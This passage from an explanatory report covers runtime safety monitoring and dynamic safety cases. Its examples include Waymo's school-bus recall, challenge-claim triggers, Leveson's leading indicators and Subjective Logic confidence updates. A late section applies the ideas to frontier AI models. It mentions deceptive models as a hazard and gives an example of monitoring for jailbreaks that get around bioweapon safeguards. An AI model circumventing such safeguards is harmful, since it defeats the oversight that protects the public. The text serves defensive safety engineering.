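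Adding another layer of monitors can't end this regress, but testing the monitor directly can make it less worrying. An operator could plant 60 artificial violations in its data and count how many the monitor reports. If it reports all 60, the 95% upper bound on the proportion it misses is about 5%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean miles. This bound applies to real violations only if the planted ones resemble them. Outside records, such as police reports and insurance claims, are a further check because they don't pass through the operator's systems. The team would have to accept any remaining doubt as a residual risk.

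Ratiu and colleagues described their set of monitors as incomplete and left testing it to future work. No field trial seems to have appeared since. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* also deals with indicators, but it is about how their readings should change confidence in a claim. For now, the closest thing to a test is to apply the monitors on paper to an operator's published record.

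### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo gives its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software could classify a car yielding to a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

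The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's field monitoring identified a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded. The company later determined that this was the first known case. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

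The rate of passes worked much as a leading indicator should, because it rose before anyone was hurt and the rise led engineers to a cause. However, Waymo's filing does not mention a threshold or a safety case claim, so it is unclear whether the rate was a safety performance indicator in the strict sense. The episode also supports the additional challenge about new faults, because a routine software release introduced the behaviour.

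#### A count from outside the company

The school district in Austin, Texas, had its own data from cameras it had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The bus drivers had not reported any passes by Waymo cars. The district found the passes when it reviewed its recordings after hearing of an incident in Georgia, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

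In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled fault, which leaves at least seven of the 19 violations unlinked. These may have had other causes, or Waymo may not have connected them to the fault.

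A count from Atlanta also suggests more than one cause. Education Week (2026) reported that schools there had recorded nine passes since May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blamed.

#### Did the fix work?

The Austin letter stressed that five of the violations came after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that it had updated the software. Some or all of those five cars may still have had the old software, which weakens this evidence against the fix. The rollout only began that day and took until 17 November, while the district's 19 recordings end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Settling the question would require matching each recording to the software version the car was running.

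Later passes are harder to dismiss. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reported one on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and the district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January.

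At least one of these passes apparently had a different cause from the recalled fault. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives preliminary findings about a pass on 12 January. The unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

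The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March. If the tickets match the earlier count of violations, there were six violations in the 16 weeks after 14 November, compared with 19 in the 12 weeks before. That is a drop of about three quarters in the weekly rate, although school holidays account for part of it. This fits Waymo's statement, in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

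The national figures are less favourable. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

That does not show that the cars became worse, because a longer period can contain more incidents at a lower rate. Only about two months passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the rollout, while NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has kept its total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. If so, the cars have probably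 improved further, though a citation requires somebody to record the pass and issue a ticket.

#### Which meta-indicators the pattern would trigger

The clearest match is meta-indicator 6, which detects further violations after a response. The pass on 1 December was enough to trigger it if the claim is that a Waymo car always stays stopped until a school bus turns off its signals. If the claim is instead that Waymo cars pass buses less often than human drivers do, whether the indicator is triggered depends on how many stopped buses each group encounters. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before it decided on the recall. The Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in total, but that figure can't be compared with Waymo's 25 without knowing the number of encounters for each group.

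Meta-indicator 6 would not distinguish the January pass from one caused by a defect in the software fix, so engineers would still have to find the root cause of each pass before deciding what to do next. The fix changed how the car weighs holding up a bus against staying still, which would not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. The January pass therefore needed a different response, such as better training for assistants and an indicator for their errors.

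The events of the autumn also fit meta-indicator 3, because new passes kept occurring while Waymo was still analysing earlier ones. That monitor calls for immediate contingency measures. The Austin district sought such a measure by demanding that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The Texas Tribune reported that Waymo refused to pause during pick-up and drop-off hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company called its recent fixes sufficient when it announced the recall. The case for a pause under this monitor would have been strongest while many cars still had a known fault, before 17 November.

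Meta-indicator 1 would not have triggered, since the recalled fault caused no collision. Waymo also pointed out that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That crash rate is a lagging indicator for a much broader claim, and it can remain good while the cars break a particular rule that protects children.

Waymo did not restrict driving near schools, so the case does not test meta-indicator 8, but another fault might. According to an NHTSA recall notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 as an interim remedy after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones at speed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes. If any did so while the restriction applied, then under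 meta-indicator 8 Waymo would need to tighten it. If Waymo had already lifted the restriction and installed a software fix, the relevant monitor would again be meta-indicator 6.

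## Choosing indicators from challenge claims, and responding when one comes true

Ratiu and colleagues started with a set of indicators and wrote challenge claims against the argument for relying on those indicators. Challenge claims can also help an operator choose the indicators. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) set out a method for this in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. They argue that existing approaches rely largely on engineering judgement or on whatever data are available, which makes the choice of monitors hard to justify. They propose searching the safety case for ways in which events on the road could make it wrong, then monitoring for those events.

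### From a claim to a trigger

The work begins before launch, once the team has a safety case. For each claim, piece of evidence, assumption or item of context, the team:

1. asks what foreseeable event in operation would defeat it
2. writes that event as a challenge claim
3. names the counter-evidence that would support the challenge
4. chooses a monitor, meaning the thing to watch
5. chooses a criterion for judging what the monitor finds
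6. sets a trigger, the value or event at which the team treats the counter-evidence as present.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call the result an operational dialectic argument. It uses GSN's symbols for challenges, but every challenge is hypothetical at launch because the counter-evidence doesn't exist yet.

Their example is part of a safety case for a self-driving car. The main claim is that the car's object detection component meets a safety requirement. One branch supports this with test results and claims that the test cases are sufficient and that the test vehicle represents the real one. The other is based on how engineers designed and developed the component. The table shows five of the nine monitors in the example. The calibration challenge is an inference from its monitor, while the other four paraphrase published challenges.

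| Challenge claim | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's performance on the road does not meet the requirement | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
| Conditions on the road differ from those predicted during development | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar features | Images outside the test distribution |
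| Somebody has changed the vehicle since launch | Physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Changes that may affect the software's performance | Notice of a modification |
| The camera is out of calibration | Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Somebody has changed the detection software since launch | Software version | Any change to the software | A car runs an unapproved version |

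The challenges concern different parts of the argument, which affects how the team should respond. A high miss rate counts against the main claim. A new sensor undercuts the test results, because the team tested a different vehicle, but it does not show that the car detects people badly. Repeating the tests could resolve the challenge from the new sensor but not the one from the high miss rate.

Only the first row looks like a typical safety indicator. The row on physical changes depends on a procedure, since somebody has to file a notice when a garage replaces a camera. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count such procedures as monitors too. The information may therefore be spread among fleet owners, independent garages, manufacturers and private owners, possibly in several countries. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a named organisation to collect it and to review every criterion regularly, even if none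 has reached its trigger.

Some triggers can fail to raise an alarm when a challenge is true. A camera that someone knocks a week after calibration will still pass the six-month check. A separate monitor in the same example covers this case by measuring how fast the camera's images drift. The image monitor can miss new combinations of familiar conditions. If the team tested low sun and wet roads but never both together, each feature of an image showing both could be within the tested range.

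The software trigger, which checks for unapproved versions, would miss a fault in an approved update, such as the official release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, separates adapting such a system from renewing its assurance. An update can improve performance without preserving safety. The survey describes testing each candidate update on fixed sets of normal and stressful cases, then running it in the background or on a small scale before giving it full control. For the self-driving car, this would mean treating every new version as a challenge to the old test results, whether or not the company had approved it.

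### What a 10% trigger can detect

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose the 10% margin because the detector did much better in tests than required. A rate 10% above the test result would still meet the requirement but would suggest that something in the safety case was wrong. The trigger is therefore meant to give warning before the car breaches its requirement.

They do not say how many miles the operator should drive before comparing the rates, and this determines how often chance alone sets off the trigger. Suppose the tests found 2 misses per 1,000 miles and the requirement allows 4. The trigger is then 2.2. An operator that checks every 1,000 miles can't count 2.2 misses, so the third miss sets it off. If misses occur at random and the rate has not changed, the probability of this is:

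P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2) ≈ 0.32

Nearly a third of the checks would raise a false alarm. A fleet that drives 20,000 miles a day would have six or seven false alarms daily.

Checking less often reduces the false alarms:

| Miles per check | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 2 | If it has risen to 2.2 | If it has doubled to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 38% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 44% | Over 99% |
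| 100,000 | 8% | 48% | Over 99% |
| 320,000 | 0.6% | 49% | Over 99% |

However many miles the fleet drives, the chance of detecting a rise of exactly 10% stays below one half. A fleet whose true rate is 2.2 will record slightly more than 2.2 about half the time and slightly less the other half. To detect this rise reliably, the operator has to set the alarm a little lower and collect enough miles to tell the two rates apart. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the distance in thousands of miles is approximately:

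n = [(1.645 × √2 + 0.842 × √2.2) / (2.2 − 2)]² ≈ 320

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The operator therefore needs about 320,000 miles and should set the alarm at about 2.13 misses per 1,000. The fleet driving 20,000 miles a day would cover that distance in 16 days. A pilot of ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take almost a year, and developers would probably have changed the software by then.

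Real misses are likely to need even more data because they cluster, and one evening of low sun can produce a dozen. The test rate is also uncertain. If the team recorded 100 misses in 50,000 test miles, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 per 1,000 miles, or about 20% either side of the measured rate. The 10% margin is smaller than that, so the trigger could go off because the tests happened to produce fewer misses than the true rate would predict.

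One solution is to use two triggers, a short check for large changes and a long one for small changes. With the same assumed rates, an alarm set at 32 misses in 10,000 miles would go off by chance in 0.8% of checks but would detect a doubled rate 91% of the time. The larger fleet covers that distance in half a day. The 320,000-mile check can then test for the 10% rise.

Loosening the trigger is a riskier way to reduce alarms. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Before the accident, the plant had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical at a safe temperature. It had also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to suit the new operating conditions, which removed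 the possibility of early warning.

### A violation as the start of an inquiry

Under UL 4600's definition, a violation falsifies the claim attached to an indicator, but Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat it as a reason to investigate whether the claim still holds, which it may. In the example with assumed rates, a car that misses 2.3 pedestrians per 1,000 miles has exceeded the trigger but still meets the requirement of at most 4. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy are not entirely consistent about this, as they also describe triggers as thresholds beyond which the safety case "can be considered no-longer valid".

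An operator can reconcile the two approaches by choosing the claim carefully. The 10% trigger fits the narrow claim that the cars' miss rate on the road is no more than 10% above the rate in tests. Exceeding that limit over enough miles is strong evidence against the claim, but it doesn't show whether the cars meet the requirement. A second indicator, with a threshold of 4, can test whether they do. If the fleet clearly exceeds 4, the team can no longer reply that the margin is large.

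The inquiry begins with an impact assessment, in which the team works out how much of the safety case the counter-evidence affects. At a minimum, it reviews every branch that refers to the trigger. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list several possibilities for the missed-pedestrian trigger:

- The test and design evidence gave the wrong picture of the detector.
- The cars are driving in conditions that the team did not expect.
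- One or more subsystems are performing worse than expected, so the risk of hitting a pedestrian is higher than anyone thought.
- The problem also undermines broader claims further up the argument.
- Somebody set the trigger badly, and the alarm is false.

The problem may also affect the whole fleet or only the cars in one region. Other monitors can help narrow down the cause. If the images are still within the tested range and every car runs approved software, but the misses come mainly from one depot with overdue calibrations, the camera is the likely cause. A camera fault can also affect other claims in the argument. The software that reads traffic lights may use the same camera, so the team has to check the claims about traffic lights too.

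After the assessment, the team either rebuts the counter-evidence or acts on it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give two examples of rebuttals. One is that there have been no significant incidents, or that other sensors are compensating for the misses. The other is that the trigger went off in an isolated case, under unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur.

Both can be too easy. Suppose the original safety case tolerates 2 camera misses per 1,000 miles because the lidar will detect the same pedestrians. If the rate reaches 2.3, the team can't simply cite the lidar again. It has to show that the lidar can also cover the additional misses, including any that share a cause with the lidar's own failures.

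The reply about unusual conditions is a prediction, which the team can test by counting how often those conditions return across the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want teams to document their rebuttals explicitly, and suggest adding them to the argument. A later reviewer could then notice that the team had dismissed four cases in a year as isolated.

If there is no good rebuttal, the operator has to restrict or ground the cars. The team must write an interim version of the safety case that states the new limits in its top claim, and monitoring continues. Once engineers have fixed the problem, the team updates the safety case again.

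The order of these steps matters because an inquiry takes time, and until it ends nobody knows whether the safety argument is valid. Loba and colleagues hold that an operator should never have an invalid safety argument after deployment. The 2023 method introduces restrictions after the team has failed to find a rebuttal, but in his later work Hawkins also allows temporary restrictions, or even a halt, while the team is still assessing the impact. The later approach is safer for a serious challenge, because if the cars kept driving normally, pedestrians would be at risk for as long as the inquiry took.

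Hawkins's method doesn't cover how to assess impact. But whenever the team decides that the argument is still strong enough, he wants it to document its reasons and have someone review them.

### Five answers to a challenge

Not every challenge needs an indicator. Hawkins sets out five ways to answer one, and expects developers to choose among them while they are building the safety case. He illustrates them with an insulin pump. Applied to the self-driving car, with invented details, they are:

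- **Rebut it.** The challenge is that a passenger might hang a bicycle in front of the camera. The developers reply with tests showing that the car will not move while anything blocks the camera.
- **Change the system or the argument.** A track test shows that the detector misses people in wheelchairs. The developers retrain it and add a claim about wheelchair users.
- **Add a confidence argument.** The people who marked pedestrians in the test recordings may have made mistakes, so the test report may be wrong. A separate argument describes their training and how a second person checked their work.
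- **Add an operational argument.** Garages may skip calibrations. The reply is that technicians have training, garages keep records and auditors inspect them. Some of this evidence will exist only when the cars are in service.
- **Monitor for it.** The cars may miss more pedestrians on the road than in the tests. The operator counts misses and sets a trigger.

The confidence argument stays separate from the main argument, as in Holloway's reconstruction of DO-178C, so that readers can still follow how the car controls each risk.

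Some challenges need both an argument against them and a way to detect whether they come true. For the pump, one challenge is that the hazard log may be incomplete. Hawkins answers it with a confidence argument about how the team looked for hazards and a process for users to report new ones. For the car, one challenge is that real conditions may differ from those in the tests. The team can argue that engineers chose the test scenes well and also monitor the camera images.

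Monitoring is the easiest answer to promise and gives the least support at launch. It gives the operator a way to find out if the challenge becomes true, but no evidence that it is false. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim would stay unsupported unless the team found other evidence against the challenge or accepted the doubt as a residual risk. Monitoring also helps only if the warning comes early enough to act on. If the first counter-evidence is likely to be a child's injury, the developers need to change the car instead of relying on monitoring.

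The method can't produce a trigger for an event that nobody foresaw. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) also criticise existing continuous assurance frameworks for needing triggers specified in advance and not supporting changes in context. They propose a standard form for documenting each defeater, including how it will be monitored, when it should be reconsidered and what risk remains after the team has dealt with it. The form can stop a team from forgetting an objection, but the team still has to think of the objection first.

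Other sources of information reduce this gap. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend periodic reviews to look for missing monitors, and Hawkins also suggests using reports from suppliers and from operators of similar systems. Schubert and colleagues also propose working upwards from individual functions. The people who built a detector may know how it fails even if nobody wrote that into the safety case. Their knowledge is especially useful for older components with poor documentation.

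There is little evidence yet on whether the method finds better indicators than experienced engineers would choose without it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated it only on their simplified car. They deferred case studies by independent engineers and observation of the resulting monitors in operation.

### Starting from a risk model

Knowing which claim has failed does not show how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai raise this objection to methods that use monitoring to check a safety argument, and they also tie their indicators to a risk model.

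They draw the model as a bow tie diagram. Threats, the events that could start an accident, are on the left. These threats lead to a hazard in the middle and then to possible harm on the right. Barriers along the way can interrupt the sequence. For their self-taxiing aircraft, one threat is obscured centreline markings on the runway. The hazard is straying too far from the centreline, and the harm is running off the side of the runway. One barrier disengages the neural network that estimates the aircraft's position, and another is emergency braking.

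Each threat has a probability of occurring, and each barrier has a probability of working. The model combines these probabilities to estimate the probability of harm. The team can also start with the highest acceptable probability of harm and divide it into a target for each threat and barrier. It can then derive an indicator from each target.

Denney and Pai show how to set a threshold for the barrier that disengages the neural network. The barrier failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, a 75% success rate. To be conservative, they add one standard deviation, about 7.5 percentage points, which gives 82.5%. They conclude that 2 or fewer failures in 10 taxi operations would confirm that the barrier works at least as well as it did in the tests.

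The numbers are illustrative, but ten operations, like 1,000 miles in the check on missed pedestrians, are too few to tell a worse barrier from bad luck. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would fail 3 or more times in 47% of sets of ten operations. The conservative margin makes false alarms more common because it makes the threshold stricter.

The model's advantage is that it estimates how much a violation changes the risk. In the practical drift example, the operator first delays disengaging the neural network, and that barrier then fails in 4 of 10 operations. The estimated probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The ratio of the new probability to the old one, which Denney and Pai call the risk ratio, is about 1.5. The aircraft remains in the same broad risk category, so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change.

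Next, the operator delays emergency braking too. The estimate rises to 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the original, and exceeds the approved level of risk. Merely marking two claims as defeated in the argument would not show the difference between a modest increase and a large one.

The ratio can look more precise than it is. Even if nothing had changed, there would be about a 22% chance of the barrier failing at least 4 times in 10 operations, so the evidence for the first increase is weak. The prototype software passes only average values through the model, but Denney and Pai plan to include the uncertainty around them.

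A similar model for the self-driving car would help with the impact assessment. Suppose a collision requires the camera and the lidar to miss the same person. If camera misses rise by 10% and the lidar is unaffected, such a collision becomes 10% more likely. If the rise comes from dirt on a cover shared by both sensors, and the dirt also doubles the share of people missed by the camera whom the lidar misses too, the risk becomes 1.1 × 2 = 2.2 times as high. The camera's miss rate triggers the same alarm in both cases, but the second needs a much stronger response.

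A risk model is less helpful for challenges that have no obvious probability. An unapproved software version or an unrepresentative test vehicle makes the model's numbers unreliable in an unknown direction. The safety argument is the better place to find these challenges. Denney and Pai would keep both the risk model and the argument, and want the indicators to remain consistent with both.

### Starting from assumptions

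Nancy Leveson, whose criticisms of safety cases Hawkins tries to answer, recommends a similar method. She defines a leading indicator as a warning that an assumption on which safety depends has failed or become dangerously weak. A statement that the assumption has failed would also work as a challenge claim.

The main difference is that Leveson starts with a hazard analysis instead of a safety argument. In her analysis, an accident is a failure to control a system, and the system includes managers, operators and procedures as well as machinery. Each control on a hazard depends on assumptions, and the operator monitors these assumptions.

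One of her examples is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. Because this advice could distract pilots during take-off or landing, designers let them switch to a mode that shows traffic but gives no avoidance instructions. The designers assumed that pilots would use this mode only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways. Using it at other times would create a new hazard, so an indicator can count those uses.

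Leveson also judges an assumption's vulnerability by whether it could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely that is. The lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787 show why she avoids such estimates. The assumed rate of the battery problem was one in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times as often. A team that had used the estimate to decide what to monitor might have left the batteries out.

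Ignoring likelihood could produce far too many indicators, because almost any assumption could plausibly fail. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and according to Leveson none helped to predict the accident. She would rank indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to and leave out any that did not help to prevent an accident. Some assumptions need attention only after a particular change, such as new air traffic procedures. For these, she proposes that the team identify such changes in advance, as "signposts", and do a new safety analysis when one occurs.

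Her method is stronger than that of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in one important respect. For each indicator, Leveson specifies the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. Their table ends at the trigger and leaves the response until after the impact assessment. Deciding on a first response in advance makes it harder for a team under commercial pressure to explain the warning away. The calibration row for the self-driving car could become:

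| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Technicians calibrate every camera at least once every six months |
| How to check | Compare the garage's records with the list of cars |
| When to check | Every Monday |
| Action if it has failed | Take overdue cars off the road the same day |

A fixed action suits this assumption because the remedy is simple and cheap. For a rise in missed pedestrians, the team could decide on only the temporary action in advance, such as a lower speed limit, and choose the permanent remedy after finding the cause.

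Leveson also extends monitoring to the organisation. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an independent authority to review technical decisions on safety. She suggests tracking how long its reviews take, because engineers might begin to work around them if they took too long. A self-driving car company could do the same for the safety reviews of its software updates. The object detection example has no such monitor, although the method of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would allow a team to challenge the claim that its development process is rigorous.

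### Safety cases for AI models after release

A dynamic safety case uses monitoring to update the safety argument throughout a system's life. Denney and Pai had helped develop the idea by 2015, but Ratiu and colleagues point out that the foundational research did not explain how to define the monitors, how to link violations to the safety case, or how to respond to those violations. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, face the same problem.

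*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for research on when and how developers should update their safety cases after deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer allowed for updates to its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The evaluators welcomed this but asked for more detail on what would make an update necessary. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's terms, the developer had promised to monitor but had not published a trigger. The evaluators gave it 23% for monitoring whether its safeguards work.

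Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the problem to how researchers have adapted safety cases for AI. Much of this work concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins et al. object that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. Their outline of a safety case covers deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, it has separate claims about development, deployment and the period after deployment.

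A challenge claim could make the last of these specific. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop a model from helping users make a biological weapon. One challenge claim is that somebody has found a reliable way around the safeguards. The developer could monitor for this by combining reports from outside researchers with a search of the model's conversations, and the trigger could be a single method that its staff can reproduce. It could decide in advance to restrict the relevant abilities until it had fixed the weakness. A trigger such as a 10% rise in harmful answers would make little sense here, because one success could be catastrophic.

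Foreseeing the challenges is the harder step. A car's safety case can limit the streets, speeds and weather in which the car will drive, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that AI models' opaque workings and open-ended uses make it particularly difficult to predict whether and how they will cause harm. A developer therefore has to rely more on ways of finding unexpected problems, such as incident reports and outside testing, than on a list of triggers written before release.

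## Turning indicator readings into degrees of confidence

A trigger has only two states, so it treats a fleet with one bad week in three years the same as a fleet with a bad week every month. Some researchers therefore attach a degree of confidence to each claim, which violations lower and clean readings raise. Denney and Pai do this with ordinary probability, using counts from operation to update the estimated chance that each barrier works. Benjamin Herd and three colleagues instead use Subjective Logic, a less common system, which they adapted to respond strongly to violations. They describe the method in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) and try it on software that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks.

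### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective Logic expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1. Belief (b) is the share that supports the claim, disbelief (d) is the share that counts against it, and uncertainty (u) is the share that the evidence has not settled. With r observations for the claim and s against it:

b = r/(r + s + W)

d = s/(r + s + W)

u = W/(r + s + W)

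The constant W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks. Herd and colleagues use the common value of 2.

In tests, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so the denominator of each fraction is 2,442. The second row of the table shows an invented smaller test with almost the same hit rate.

| Test | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,334 hits, 106 misses | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
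| 22 hits, 1 miss | 0.880 | 0.040 | 0.080 |

Both detectors found about 95.7% of the cones, but the three numbers also show how much evidence lies behind that percentage.

A large test can still use unrepresentative images, so Herd and colleagues add extra uncertainty to the detector's opinion before using it. This adjustment can affect the opinion more than the test results do. If a team raised the uncertainty, u, to 0.2 and kept the ratio of hits to misses, the 2,440 results would count as only eight.

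The belief of 0.956 is also easy to misread because it is almost exactly the detector's hit rate. How strongly the tests support a claim depends on the hit rate it requires. If all hit rates were equally likely beforehand, these results would give a probability of about 93% that the true rate is above 95%, but well under 1% that it is above 97%. An engineer who wrote 0.956 beside a claim that required 97% would be recording strong belief in a claim that the test results are strong evidence against.

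### How a reading changes the opinion

Once the detector is running, a monitor compares its output with the cones present. A frame (a single camera image) counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor groups frames into windows of ten and uses the same three formulas to turn each window into an opinion. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.833 and no disbelief. Seven good frames and three violations give a belief of 0.583 and a disbelief of 0.25.

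The update rule is:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the current opinion about the claim, ω_SPI is the opinion from the latest window, and ω′ is the updated opinion. The calculation has two steps:

1. Cumulative fusion (⊕) pools the window's evidence with the earlier evidence. If both opinions use the same W, this amounts to adding up the counts.
2. Negation (¬) swaps the window's belief and disbelief, which produces an opinion that the indicator has been violated. This opinion then challenges the pooled one (⊠). The challenge moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged, so Herd and colleagues call it a refuting challenger.

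A clean window contains no disbelief, so the second step has no effect and belief rises gradually. After a violation, the penalty is proportional to the window's disbelief. The table assumes the simplest version of this penalty, in which a disbelief of 0.25 moves a quarter of the claim's belief. The table's starting point is the cone detector's opinion with uncertainty raised to 0.2.

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Belief from adding counts only |
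|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.765 | 0.035 | 0.200 | 0.765 |
| First clean window | 0.883 | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.883 |
| Second clean window | 0.922 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.922 |
| Window with three violations | 0.650 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.866 |
| Third clean window | 0.720 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.893 |

The last column shows the standard Bayesian update, which stops after the first step. Belief returns to 0.922 after three clean windows under that update, and after 14 with the refuting challenger.

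Herd and colleagues depart from Bayesian updating because they want violations to prompt quick action, and a Bayesian estimate based on a long record can change slowly. If the detector kept its full test record of 2,334 hits and 106 misses, adding a window with three violations would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. With the penalty, belief would fall to 0.716.

The faster reaction makes the updated belief harder to interpret. A fall to 0.716 has the same effect as reclassifying 585 past hits as misses, although nobody has found anything wrong with those results. The belief also depends on the order of the windows. In the table's example, it ends at 0.650 when the bad window follows the two clean ones and at 0.775 when the bad window comes first, while Bayesian counting gives 0.866 in either order. The updated belief therefore works better as an alarm level than as an estimate of how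 often the detector finds cones.

### The simulation, and the assumption of independent windows

Herd and colleagues tested the detector on roadworks in CARLA, a driving simulator, under different conditions. In one scene the detector got several cones wrong, probably because other cones partly hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly, and the final opinion was more certain but less favourable than the first. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time stretch left more uncertainty because it supplied less evidence.

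These results show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but not that its belief values correspond to actual danger, because the experiment did not compare them with later collisions or experts' judgements. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road would have to get from a second sensor or a human reviewer.

The method assumes that windows are independent, but neighbouring windows can show the same cones in the same light even when they share no frames. At ten frames a second, a minute in an easy construction zone would produce 60 clean windows and raise belief from 0.765 to 0.996.

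A standard correction for clustered data shows how much of that rise might be spurious. If n frames have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent frames:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 600 frames and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about 10. Belief would then rise to 0.88, and uncertainty would be 0.10 instead of 0.003.

The same assumption also exaggerates the effect of violations. If one hidden cone causes three violations in each of four consecutive windows, the rule applies the penalty four times, and belief falls from 0.922 to 0.33. Herd and colleagues leave the correlation between windows to future work. In the meantime, an operator could count each construction zone once, which would give fewer but more nearly independent observations.

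Two details of the monitor could also raise confidence for the wrong reason. Frames with no cones in range count as successes, so a detector that had stopped working would still produce clean windows on an empty road. After 100 such windows, belief would be above 0.99. The monitor tolerates any frame in which the detector finds more than half of the cones, so a detector that found only three cones out of five in every frame, a hit rate of 60%, would never cause a violation. Cumulative fusion is meant for evidence about the same claim, but the tests measure the share of cones found, while the monitor measures how often the detector fails badly.

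Herd and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. They suggest that operators could act when disbelief passes a set level, but only if the drop in confidence lasts for a minimum number of observations. They would also let uncertainty grow again when there is no new evidence, and would keep leading and lagging indicators under separate claims to avoid counting the same problem twice.

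### NASA's test of confidence calculations

A safety case also has to combine confidence in many claims. Before reconstructing DO-178C, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for doing this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. Nine techniques gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for the test.

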